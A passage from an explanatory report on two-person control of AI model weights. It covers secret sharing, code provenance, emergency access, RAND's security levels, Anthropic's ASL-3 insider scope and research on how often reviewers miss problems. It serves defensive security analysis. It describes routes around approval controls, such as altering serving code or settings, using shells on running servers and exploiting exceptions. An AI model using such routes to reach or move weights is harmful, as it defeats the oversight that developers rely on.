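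ISE-T has a more basic limitation for model weights because it compares only changes, so it would not detect an administrator reading a file. Each administrator works in a copy of the machine's file system, and users in the trial could download software from the internet while they worked. If the copy contained the weights, an administrator might send them out, and the comparison would not reveal it. Duplication is better suited to protecting the rules that control access to the weights, such as the list of approvers or firewall settings, where an unauthorised change could expose the files.

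Potter and colleagues say that duplication is too expensive for many commercial sites, and they offer two cheaper modes. In the first, a junior administrator does the work and a senior one approves the finished change. Unlike ordinary approval, this lets the second person inspect the actual result before it takes effect. In the second, one administrator acts alone and the change takes effect immediately. An auditor later reviews it against the task in the company's issue tracker. They acknowledge that this gives a malicious administrator time to create a back door before the review.

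### Sharing a key

An approval requirement depends on software to block unapproved requests, so anyone who controls that software can bypass the requirement. Encryption can reduce this dependence by making the data unreadable without a second person's key.

*The NSA and Snowden* describes a simple design for moving files by USB stick. One administrator copies the data, and the software encrypts it with the public key of another administrator, called Julia, and rejects the first administrator's own key. Only Julia's matching secret key can decrypt the data, so the first administrator could take the stick home but not read it. Julia can read the data once she has the stick, so other controls must protect it from then on.

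Shamir's scheme goes further, because no holder can read anything alone. A example with small numbers can illustrate the straight-line method from the first section. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 17, much as hours on a clock wrap around at 12.

Let the secret be 13. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number from 0 to 16 as the slope of the line, in this case 10, which gives

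f(x) = 13 + 10x (modulo 17).

The shares are points on this line:

- f(1) = 23, which leaves 6, so the first holder gets (1, 6).
- f(2) = 33, which leaves 16, so the second holder gets (2, 16).
- f(3) = 43, which leaves 9, so the third holder gets (3, 9).

The first two holders can recover the secret by combining their shares. Moving from x = 1 to x = 2 raises the value from 6 to 16, so the slope is 10. The secret is the value at x = 0, which is 6 − 10 = −4, or 13 modulo 17.

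The first and third holders can do the same. Their values differ by 3 over two steps, so twice the slope must equal 3 modulo 17. The slope is again 10, because 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17. The secret is again 13.

Now suppose the first holder tries to find the secret alone. He knows that the line passes through (1, 6), so the secret plus the slope must equal 6 modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 6; if it were 5, the slope would be 1; and if it were 13, the slope would be 10. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so he learns nothing about the secret from his share.

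This result depends on modular arithmetic. With ordinary non-negative whole numbers, a share of (1, 6) would reveal that the secret is at most 6. Real systems use the same procedure with a prime, often more than 70 digits long, that is larger than any possible key.

Pedersen's example of such a scheme is ICANN's recovery key, which any five of its seven holders can use together. The holders are volunteers from the internet community in different countries, not ICANN employees. Their cards would be needed only if ICANN lost the devices that hold the signing key for the top level of the internet's address system and had to restore an encrypted backup. Four holders could learn nothing about the recovery key from their cards, but if three cards were lost, the backup could not be restored.

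ICANN chooses outsiders as key holders, so unlike an engineer and her colleague, they do not share an employer or a manager. An AI developer could similarly encrypt its weight backups and give shares of the key to people in different departments, or to someone outside the company.

In key sharing, the person who sets up the scheme may learn the key, and so may whoever controls the computer that combines the shares. Splitting and recombining the key should therefore take place inside a tamper-resistant device that never releases the whole key. Key sharing also protects stored weights better than weights in use, because a server answering customers' questions normally needs the decrypted weights in its memory, where an attacker who controls the server may be able to read them without any shares.

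### Programs that read the weights

A person cannot approve every read by the programs that train a model and serve it to customers, so the developer gives each program its own account, called a service account, with standing access to the files it needs. For these accounts, the two-person rule has to apply earlier, when someone writes or changes the program.

Suppose the engineer has no access to the weights but can modify the serving program on her own. She adds a few lines that send the weights to another server and starts the new version. The storage system allows the read because the usual service account is reading the usual files. She has bypassed the whole request sequence without deceiving an approver. Code review, in which a colleague must accept a change before it is added to the company's main code, is therefore a form of access control for weights.

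Review protects the weights only if the reviewed code is also the code that runs. Google built a system called Binary Authorization for Borg to check this (Borg is the software that runs programs across its data centres). Google designed it mainly to stop one employee from using a program to reach customers' data, but the same process would work for weights:

1. An engineer proposes a change, and a second engineer reviews and accepts it.
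2. A central build system turns the accepted source code into a runnable program. It also signs a record, called provenance, of which code went in.
3. When someone tries to start the program, an automatic check compares the record with the policy for that service.
4. If the program meets the policy, it can run under the service account that has access to the data.

A program that the engineer built on her own laptop would have no valid record and would fail at the third step.

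Google later used this experience in creating SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification that any company can adopt. Version 1.2, published in November 2025, has separate levels for builds and source code. The build levels concern how well a company can trust the record of how it made a program. The source levels concern who can change the code, and the highest, level 4, requires two trusted people to agree to each change in the protected parts of a repository. A developer needs both, because a program can have a perfect build record even if one person put a back door in its code.

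Duplication can help at the build stage, where it costs much less than a second administrator. In the ISE-T trial, all nine users compiled the same program from source and obtained equivalent results. Two separately managed build systems could likewise compile the same reviewed code, and comparing their output would reveal if one system were corrupted. Some software would first need changes to make its output consistent. Potter and colleagues mention the Linux kernel, which modifies its source during the build, for example to record the time, and so produces a different file each time.

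Several ways around the rule remain even when a company reviews all of its own code. A reviewed program may use a setting to determine where it sends data, and changing that setting is then as powerful as changing the code. Engineers may also be able to open a command line on a running server to diagnose a fault, and from there read whatever the program can read. The company has to put these routes under the same rule or close them. The policy that defines the rule also needs protection, because an engineer who can edit it alone can exempt her own program.

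### Availability and emergency access

Requiring more people to authorize an action makes it more likely that one of them is unavailable. Suppose each keyholder can be reached 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If there are two keyholders and both are needed, authorization is possible 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. Adding a third keyholder while still requiring only two raises this to 97.2 per cent, which is the 72.9 per cent chance that all three are available plus the 24.3 per cent chance that exactly two are.

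| Arrangement | Available | Smallest groups able to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90.0% | 1 person |
| 2-of-2 | 81.0% | 1 pair |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 3 different pairs |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 10 different groups of three |
| 5-of-7 | 97.4% | 21 different groups of five |

The spare holder reduces security. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, three different pairs could misuse the key together, compared with one pair in a 2-of-2 arrangement. Moving to 3-of-5 improves availability again and makes misuse require a third conspirator, but it also requires finding five suitable people and interrupting three of them each time the key is needed.

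Ordinary approval is less affected by absences, because the requester is already present and needs only one colleague. If each possible approver is reachable 90 per cent of the time, at least one of two will be reachable 99 per cent of the time, and at least one of three 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures assume that absences are unrelated, but a public holiday can remove most of a team at once, and a network failure can cut off every approver along with the approval system.

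Organisations therefore provide emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. Some go further and do not restrict access in advance. Several medical institutions let any authenticated clinician see any patient's record, because excessive restrictions could lead to deaths. In one power-grid control room, anyone present could operate anything, because logging in during an emergency would take too long.

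A developer can keep a narrower exception by naming in advance who may use emergency access, usually the engineers on call. The engineer must still prove her identity and give a reason, but the system grants access immediately and alerts her colleagues and the security team at the same time. The access should expire soon afterward. Someone else then reviews what she did, as Potter and colleagues propose for an administrator who has to act before a second one is available. Frequent use suggests either that people are avoiding the normal procedure or that it has too few approvers.

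Reviewing emergency access only afterwards works badly for weights, because a reviewer can reverse a changed setting but not a theft. An insider might also cause a fault deliberately to invoke the emergency exception. The safest design limits what emergency access can do. An engineer dealing with a failure at night may need to restart servers, block a network connection or return to an earlier version of a program, none of which requires reading the weights. If she must export a full copy, the developer can still require a second person and keep enough approvers on call to make that practical.

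## What AI developers' security standards require for weight access

Anthropic first publicly called for two-party control in July 2023, saying it should apply to every system used for frontier AI. It argued largely from precedent, citing bank vaults and multi-party review in manufacturing, food production, medical devices and finance. It claimed that major technology companies already used the same pattern to defend against advanced attackers and insiders, and that a new AI company without a large firm's resources could adopt it too.

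Anthropic said it was still "in the process of implementing" the measures it recommended. To spread them, it proposed that governments require two-party control and secure software development from any AI company or cloud provider that sells to them. Because US cloud companies host many frontier developers, this purchasing rule would have much the same reach as regulation and could take effect sooner.

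Anthropic's proposal did not specify which actions need a second person, how many approvers there should be, or who may approve. RAND's 2024 report gave some of these details.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers sorted protections for weights into five levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. They interviewed 32 people: 14 staff of frontier AI companies, 12 security specialists from government and industry, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. RAND offers the levels as a rough way to compare a company's protections with what experts expect, and warns against treating them as a standard.

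At SL1, a company limits weight access to relevant groups of employees and logs which account reached the weights and when. SL2 also requires a hardware security key for direct access to the weights, work on code that can reach them, and work on any code or settings that affect their security. Employees must use the key again for each action or after a short pause, such as a minute. The system records everything in a log that nobody can edit. But access can still extend to the whole development team, and each member can act alone. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

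A second person first appears at SL3. This level is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. It involves other people in three ways:

- At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code.
- Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. They also fix the number of copies in advance.
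- Security staff must review every sensitive action before it takes effect, even if this causes a significant delay.

These rules are considerably stricter than requiring one requester and one approver. At SL3, an engineer who wants to copy a model to new servers needs consent from several people, including at least one executive who probably does not share her workload or friends. RAND does not specify whether the person who writes a code update counts as one of its two approvers. If the writer does not count, each update requires three people.

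RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the approval of security-relevant code. It lists three ways someone might do so: a feature that forces a change through, direct access to the files without the usual tools, and existing software flaws.

SL3 also relies less on the approver's judgement, because even authorised users may not read the weights directly. They can use an interface that security staff have certified as hard to abuse, run their own code on a server with an egress limit, or work freely on an isolated computer in a controlled room. RAND suggests limits of 100 people for the server, 50 for the isolated computer and 20 for making copies. Nobody has standing access, and no third-party service has access to the weights. Many existing tools would fail these requirements, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal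 workings), because they give users the full weights.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND believes better interfaces would make such cuts less disruptive, because engineers who can do their work without reading the weights do not need access to them.

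SL3 also requires a company to test these arrangements against insider theft. The company hires an outside team, gives it employee credentials and the system's design and code, and has it try to steal the weights. This is more demanding than checking that an approval screen exists, because the team can look for ways around the screen.

SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and it accounts for two people being compromised at once. Guards and electronic systems must prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the machines without further approval. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must be delayed, for example by 24 hours, so that several people have time to notice and block a malicious change. RAND intends this delay to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve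 a change overnight. The timer on a launch command from a single missile control centre serves the same purpose.

RAND's staff rules borrow more directly from nuclear custody. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a program comparable to the armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program. The developer also runs some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, so insiders have a harder time planning around them.

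At SL5, even authorised staff may not interact with the system alone. This is the closest equivalent to the Air Force's no-lone zone, because the second person stays for the work rather than only approving it at the start. Several people must also review and approve any information that leaves the isolated network. RAND rules out most of what developers mean by emergency access, because lost keys cannot be recovered and the company must never break a security policy, even to repair a system that is down.

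RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Constant supervision is likely one of them, so experts probably agree least about the strictest form of the two-person rule.

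### What Anthropic activated in May 2025

Anthropic sets its own requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original version as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against the theft of weights, if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. ASL-3 is one such set of safeguards.

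In October 2024, before it needed ASL-3 controls, Anthropic listed the ones it planned to use, describing the list as non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights through multi-party authorization and mandatory code review. For access, an employee would have to use a hardware device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. Researchers would receive tools that did not give them direct access to the weights.

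Seven months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed the protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that two-party control was in operation as one of more than 100 new controls. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, provide a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

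Anthropic's reported practice closely matches its plan from October 2024. But Anthropic does not say publicly how many people may approve a request, whether approvers must come from another team, how long access lasts or whether the requester can take a full copy during that time. These details determine how strong the control is. A company has good reason to hide some of them from attackers. Still, Anthropic's description fits both a rule that lets any of 200 colleagues approve a request and a much stronger one that requires a security officer's approval.

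The standards also cover code that could expose the weights. For repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change and additional reviews on some, and it assigns critical parts of the code to named teams. It also secures its software builds with the SLSA specification. RAND's SL3 goes further by requiring two people to approve every update to sensitive code.

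Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For example, Claude helps speed up the second review when someone slightly edits a change after a colleague has approved it. The company describes this as a supplement to its review process. If Claude's approval ever replaced the colleague's, only one human would have agreed to the final version.

Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its further steps. It does not say how many exceptions and bypasses exist or whether any affect two-party control. Exceptions are normal in a new security programme, as the NSA's experience showed, but even a few can weaken an access control substantially. If 99 of 100 routes to the weights require approval, a thief who knows about the remaining one can use it without approval.

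The evidence that the controls work comes mainly from Anthropic. The company reports that outside auditors examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and that penetration testers regularly simulate attacks. It also holds several general security certifications, some of which required audits. It does not report what any auditor concluded about two-party control. A design audit can establish that the right controls are planned, but checking whether approvers read requests and whether anyone bypasses approval requires examining actual requests.

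### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

The stated aim of the ASL-3 security standard is to make Anthropic highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. Its list of relevant attackers includes hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". A footnote then divides the employees into two groups:

- A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
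- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

The standard covers only basic insiders. Whether an insider is basic or sophisticated depends on their access to the weights, not their skill. An engineer who copies weights to new servers counts as sophisticated even if she knows little about security. An accountant who cannot request access is a basic insider, even if she is an expert hacker.

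This exclusion was new when Anthropic activated ASL-3. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It called the change a minor revision, but the change was major for two-party control, because that control applies to people who can request access to the weights, and the standard now leaves them out. Anthropic still requires them to get approval, but it no longer claims to be highly protected against them.

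Two-party control is still useful within the narrower scope. A criminal group that took over an engineer's account would also need her physical key (or control of a device on which she had just used it), a convincing justification and a colleague's consent. Anthropic says it uses the control because it makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights.

Automatic expiry also reduces the chance that a compromised account has access to the weights. Suppose 100 engineers each need the weights for one hour a week. With standing access, an intruder who takes over any of their accounts can reach the weights at any time. With one-hour permissions, each account has access for only one of the week's 168 hours, so an intruder who arrives at a random moment has about a 0.6 per cent chance of having access. Otherwise, he has to file a request, which creates a record and gives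 someone a chance to refuse. Security staff also have fewer open permissions to watch.

The control helps against basic insiders for the same reason. The accountant cannot file a request, so she has to either take over the account of someone who can, or find a flaw that extends her own access. Anthropic lists the second method, known as privilege escalation, among the six main routes of attack it considered.

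Bribery and threats make the scope's boundary hard to justify, because criminal groups and corporate spies are inside it but an engineer they have bribed is outside. RAND asked its experts how likely various attackers were to succeed with each method. For attackers at the level of cybercrime syndicates, it puts the chance of success at 60 to 80 per cent for both bribery and extortion. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion about an arbitrary attacker and target, so they may not hold for Anthropic. But they suggest that a capable group would consider paying someone who can request access before trying to defeat the technical controls.

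Anthropic has a defence of the narrower scope. It activated ASL-3 mainly because of people with basic technical training who might use a model to build biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and few such people work with its weights. Protection against trusted staff is also expensive, and the company has committed to strengthening this protection as it prepares for higher security levels. But an engineer with no interest in weapons who sells the weights, or publishes them in anger, could still put them in the hands of the groups that ASL-3 is meant to stop.

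A company that meets Anthropic's ASL-3 does not necessarily meet RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. Both standards cover criminal groups and involve a second person, but SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees and makes no exception for those with access.

### Staff at cloud providers

Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres need a copy of the weights to run it. In late 2025, this led to a public dispute over who counts as an insider.

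A critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy, in which it promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The three cloud companies whose machines run Claude could have such teams, and with a senior executive's backing, a team could get physical access to those machines and extract the weights. The critic did not think this likely, but pointed out that the policy made no exception for unlikely attackers.

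Anthropic employees answered that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including the cloud, though it could not discuss particular partners. Their other answer was that the scenario had been out of scope since May 2025 because the people involved would be sophisticated insiders. Under this second answer, an "insider" is anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer.

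CISA counts vendors and contractors as insiders, as Anthropic's reading requires. But Anthropic attached its footnote to the words "internal employees", which favours the critic. The footnote also refers to access to *systems* that process weights, and a data centre technician may have such access without permission to see the weights. An Anthropic employee said he had understood the footnote to mean authorised access to the weights, acknowledged that he did not know why the wording was different, and said he would argue for clarification in the next version.

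The number of people the standard excludes depends on how it is read. The critic had expected about 50 to 100, and estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if the group included everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access and believed that most of the excluded group worked at Anthropic, but neither side published a count.

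They also disagreed about whether the theft was feasible. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its cloud hardware so that its own staff cannot access customers' data, and that an outside review found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such protections, and cited a paper in which Anthropic described further measures that most data centres had not adopted.

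Two-party control cannot resolve this dispute, because a technician who reads the weights from a server's memory never files a request that an approver could refuse. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent protections, including multi-party code review, audit logs, defences against insiders and approval controls for deploying models. These make it harder for one person at a partner company to change the software or start a new copy of the model. To protect the weights from someone who opens the machine, Anthropic has to rely on hardware that keeps them encrypted.

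### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. The new policy involves Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from the company's deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed safety goals with target dates. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the Roadmap's items are "public goals" and not commitments.

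Besides setting goals for new protections, the Roadmap commits Anthropic to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February 2026, when ASL-3 applied to its most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic adds that its specific tools and methods may change, and that it cannot guarantee how effective they will be against future attackers. Under these terms, it could replace two-party control with another measure it judged equally rigorous.

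Two of the goals concern insiders. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements to protect its weights and training process. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". If this works, it will cover what requesters do after approval. It would also cover engineers with legitimate access, whom ASL-3 leaves out.

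Anthropic removes passages from the public version of its Roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections, but it shares the full text with all full-time employees. This helps staff coordinate and hold the company to its goals, but it also gives them all information that the company considers too useful to outside attackers to publish. Under RAND's SL4, a company would treat the details of the system that protects its weights as sensitive and share them more carefully.

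Anthropic has also begun to explore the isolation that RAND describes at SL5. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. Anthropic acknowledges in *Previous goals* (2026) that the project did not focus on corresponding physical security controls. Supervised access, the strict form of the two-person rule, is one of RAND's physical controls, so the prototypes do not show that Anthropic has tried it. The company added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres on 19 October.

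Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers at Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to internal information than external evaluators usually get. Neither arrangement is specifically about access to weights, but an embedded evaluator could ask for the figures that matter most here: how many requests employees make, how many of those requests approvers refuse, and how many routes to the weights still bypass the rule.

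### Which documents name a second person

The table compares Anthropic's public statements with RAND's levels. The last column is empty in RAND's rows because the levels are benchmarks and do not describe any company's practice.

| Document or level | Is a second person named? | For which actions | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 and SL2 | No | None; the company restricts and logs access | – |
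| RAND, SL3 | Yes | Updates to sensitive code, full copies of the weights, security review of other sensitive actions | – |
| RAND, SL4 | Yes | Adds a barrier against pairs who try to reach the machines, and a delay so that several people can review code changes | – |
| RAND, SL5 | Yes | Adds every interaction with the system, and any information that leaves the isolated network | – |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Yes | Access to all systems for developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models | None reported; implementation was under way |
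| Anthropic, October 2024 plan | Yes | Access to weights, changes to production code | None; a non-binding plan |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Each employee's request for access to weights, with extra reviews of some code changes | Anthropic reports outside audits of the initial design, but no findings on this control |
| Anthropic, October 2026 Roadmap | Not in the public text | Not stated | None reported for this control |

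The Roadmap doesn't mention two-party control, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped it. The public text is incomplete and mostly lists new goals, and in it Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as rigorous as before. Most likely, the control is still in place and Anthropic probably saw no need to describe it again.

As RAND noted in 2024, several laboratories have published frameworks that match security requirements to a model's capabilities, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company chooses its own controls and its own definition of an insider, so Anthropic's rules in the table are not evidence of what the others require.

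## How often a second reviewer catches a bad request

Anthropic has published the steps an employee must follow to get access to its model weights, but not how often approvers refuse requests. The closest evidence comes from other jobs where people check each other's work. Researchers have found that nurses checking each other's medication doses and programmers reviewing each other's code both miss many errors.

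### What the approver sees

When an engineer asks to copy a model to new servers, the second reviewer sees her name, the details she entered and perhaps the command she intends to run. The reviewer can catch a bad request only if something in it looks wrong.

An approver who knows the task should find it odd when an engineer requests a week's access for an hour's work. He can also discover that a project is invented by asking the engineer's manager, if he thinks to ask. But a careful thief waits until her team really needs the model on new servers, volunteers for the job and files the same request an honest colleague would. She then steals the weights during the period of access, when the approver is no longer involved.

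Closer attention does not help an approver catch a truthful request of this kind. If half of all attempted thefts began with such a request, even a perfect approver would stop only the other half.

Bad requests are also so rare that it is hard to stay alert for them. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious and that an approver handles 100 a year. He would see a malicious one about once a century. If he also questions 2 per cent of honest requests, he will raise about 200 false alarms for every malicious request he sees. Each false alarm will delay a colleague, so he will learn to approve requests without questioning them.

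### Double-checking medication

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know the type of check then compared the observations with the patients' medical records to find errors.

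Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of their checks (1 per cent) were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose she had just worked out. The remaining 6.5 per cent had an incomplete check or none.

Double-checking made no clear difference to the number of errors in these doses. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 would mean no difference, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21. That range is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a modest harm, partly because only 231 doses went without a full check. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to establish how well independent checking works.

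The results were better where checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and errors were less likely when they did, with an odds ratio of 0.71. Perhaps a nurse who asks for an optional check already suspects a problem, so both nurses look properly. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors regardless, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

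Other hospital research is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, three of them randomised, and their quality varied considerably. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation study, hospital staff had to spot errors and avoid hazards while giving an opioid. Only 55 per cent noticed a documented allergy, and 60 per cent noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record. The typical participant carried out one of the seven steps of a double-check. Doctors were better at noticing allergies, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates, so a mixed pair might catch more than two people with the same training.

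An access request primes the approver by design, because he starts from the requester's account of what she needs and why. To check independently, he would look up which copies the team needs in the project records before reading her request. This would take longer, but few people request whole copies of the weights. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues timed took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 1,000 requests a year would take 107 hours, or less than three working weeks.

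*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. Approvers at an AI company probably share most of these problems. They must also catch thieves who try to hide what they are doing, a problem nurses rarely face because a colleague who has drawn up the wrong dose wants the mistake found. Hospital results are therefore a reasonable guide to how well approvers catch honest errors, but they probably overstate how well approvers would catch theft.

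### Planted flaws in code review

Code review matters for weight security because anyone who can change a program that reads the weights may be able to steal them without filing an access request. Researchers can also test code review more directly than hospital checks, by planting a flaw and counting how many reviewers find it.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change was about 140 lines long and contained one of two security flaws. One version was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data. The other failed to reject negative numbers. Participants could find either flaw from the code on their screen.

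The researchers did not mention security at first. After the review, they told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Many then found it, but 60 participants (41 per cent) still did not. The textbook flaw was much easier to find than the less familiar one.

In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions help. The researchers gave 150 participants code with two planted flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption algorithm. They gave one group no special instructions and told another to look for security problems. Two more groups also had to work through a security checklist, and one of those groups had a checklist tailored to the planted flaws.

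Reviewers who were told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability as those who were not. Neither checklist significantly improved detection further. An AI developer could easily apply this by asking approvers to consider how a request might help someone steal the weights, not only whether it looks correct. Adding more checkboxes to the approval form would probably help less.

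Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite research on the Chromium web browser in which only about 1 per cent of reviewers' comments were about possible security flaws.

Both experiments used online participants with no responsibility for the code, and a developer's security engineers may do better. In other respects the tests were easier than the real task. The reviewers had the flaw in front of them, while someone who approves access sees only a description of what the requester plans to do. The flaws also resembled honest mistakes. An insider who wanted a change to survive review would avoid the textbook kind. (Duplication, as in ISE-T, gets round this difficulty because nobody has to recognise the flaw.)

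### Whether more guards mean more security

Adding a second reviewer to catch what the first misses may not improve security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his main arguments.

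Sagan illustrated common-cause failure with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps a plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft, just as an extra guard could turn out to work for the attackers. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures disable all the other engines. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing. A plane with one engine then has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. With two engines the chance falls to 8.2 per cent: 7.8 per cent from a failure that spreads and 0.4 per cent from two separate breakdowns. With three engines it rises to 11.5 per cent, which is higher than with one.

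People who expect a colleague to catch a problem may also make less effort themselves. Sagan called this social shirking and pointed out that engineers seldom consider it because mechanical parts are unaware of each other.

His last argument was that extra protection can encourage people to take extra risks. He saw this in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers feared that cold weather would affect a seal in the booster rocket, and four senior managers at their company at first supported delaying the launch. They changed their minds after an official reminded them of a second seal behind the first, but the cold affected both.

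Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another but objected that there was no public data on the size of the effect. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, so it never reaches zero. If the guards' chances of stopping an attack combine independently, two guards are 84 per cent effective in Sagan's model and 87 per cent in Bunn's. For four guards, the figures are 76 and 92 per cent.

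In both models, two guards are better than one. Sagan's numbers are therefore a reason not to add a third or fourth approver, but they don't justify going back to one person acting alone. Bunn also observed that a small team may have too few people for a two-person rule, so hiring can make the rule possible.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasoning in a computer simulation. Adding guards backfired when it brought in more infiltrators and stretched the organisation's ability to supervise its staff, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not cause a backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation largely from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true, but not whether real guards behave this way.

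The hospital study is a partial test with real people. In primed checking, a mistake by the first nurse can mislead the second, so both can fail from a common cause. Shirking would also explain why optional checks were associated with fewer errors while compulsory ones were not, though there are other possible explanations. Westbrook and colleagues did not find that a second nurse made errors more likely, so their results support the view that a second person can add very little, but not Sagan's stronger warning that extra people can make things worse.

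### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Under a rule with one requester and one approver, an honest requester may notice her own mistake, and the approver may catch it if she doesn't. If the requester is trying to steal the weights, the approver is the only check. RAND's SL3 adds reviewers by requiring several people to approve each full copy of the weights, though extra reviewers help less the more often they all miss the same problems.

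Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad requests. If their misses are independent, both miss the same request 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. But suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as an out-of-date project plan that both trust. Both reviewers then miss 2 per cent of bad requests for that reason. Each also misses another 8 per cent for separate reasons, and these misses coincide 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 per cent of the time. In total, both reviewers miss about 2.6 per cent of bad requests.

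| Share of misses with a common cause | One reviewer misses | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| One half | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

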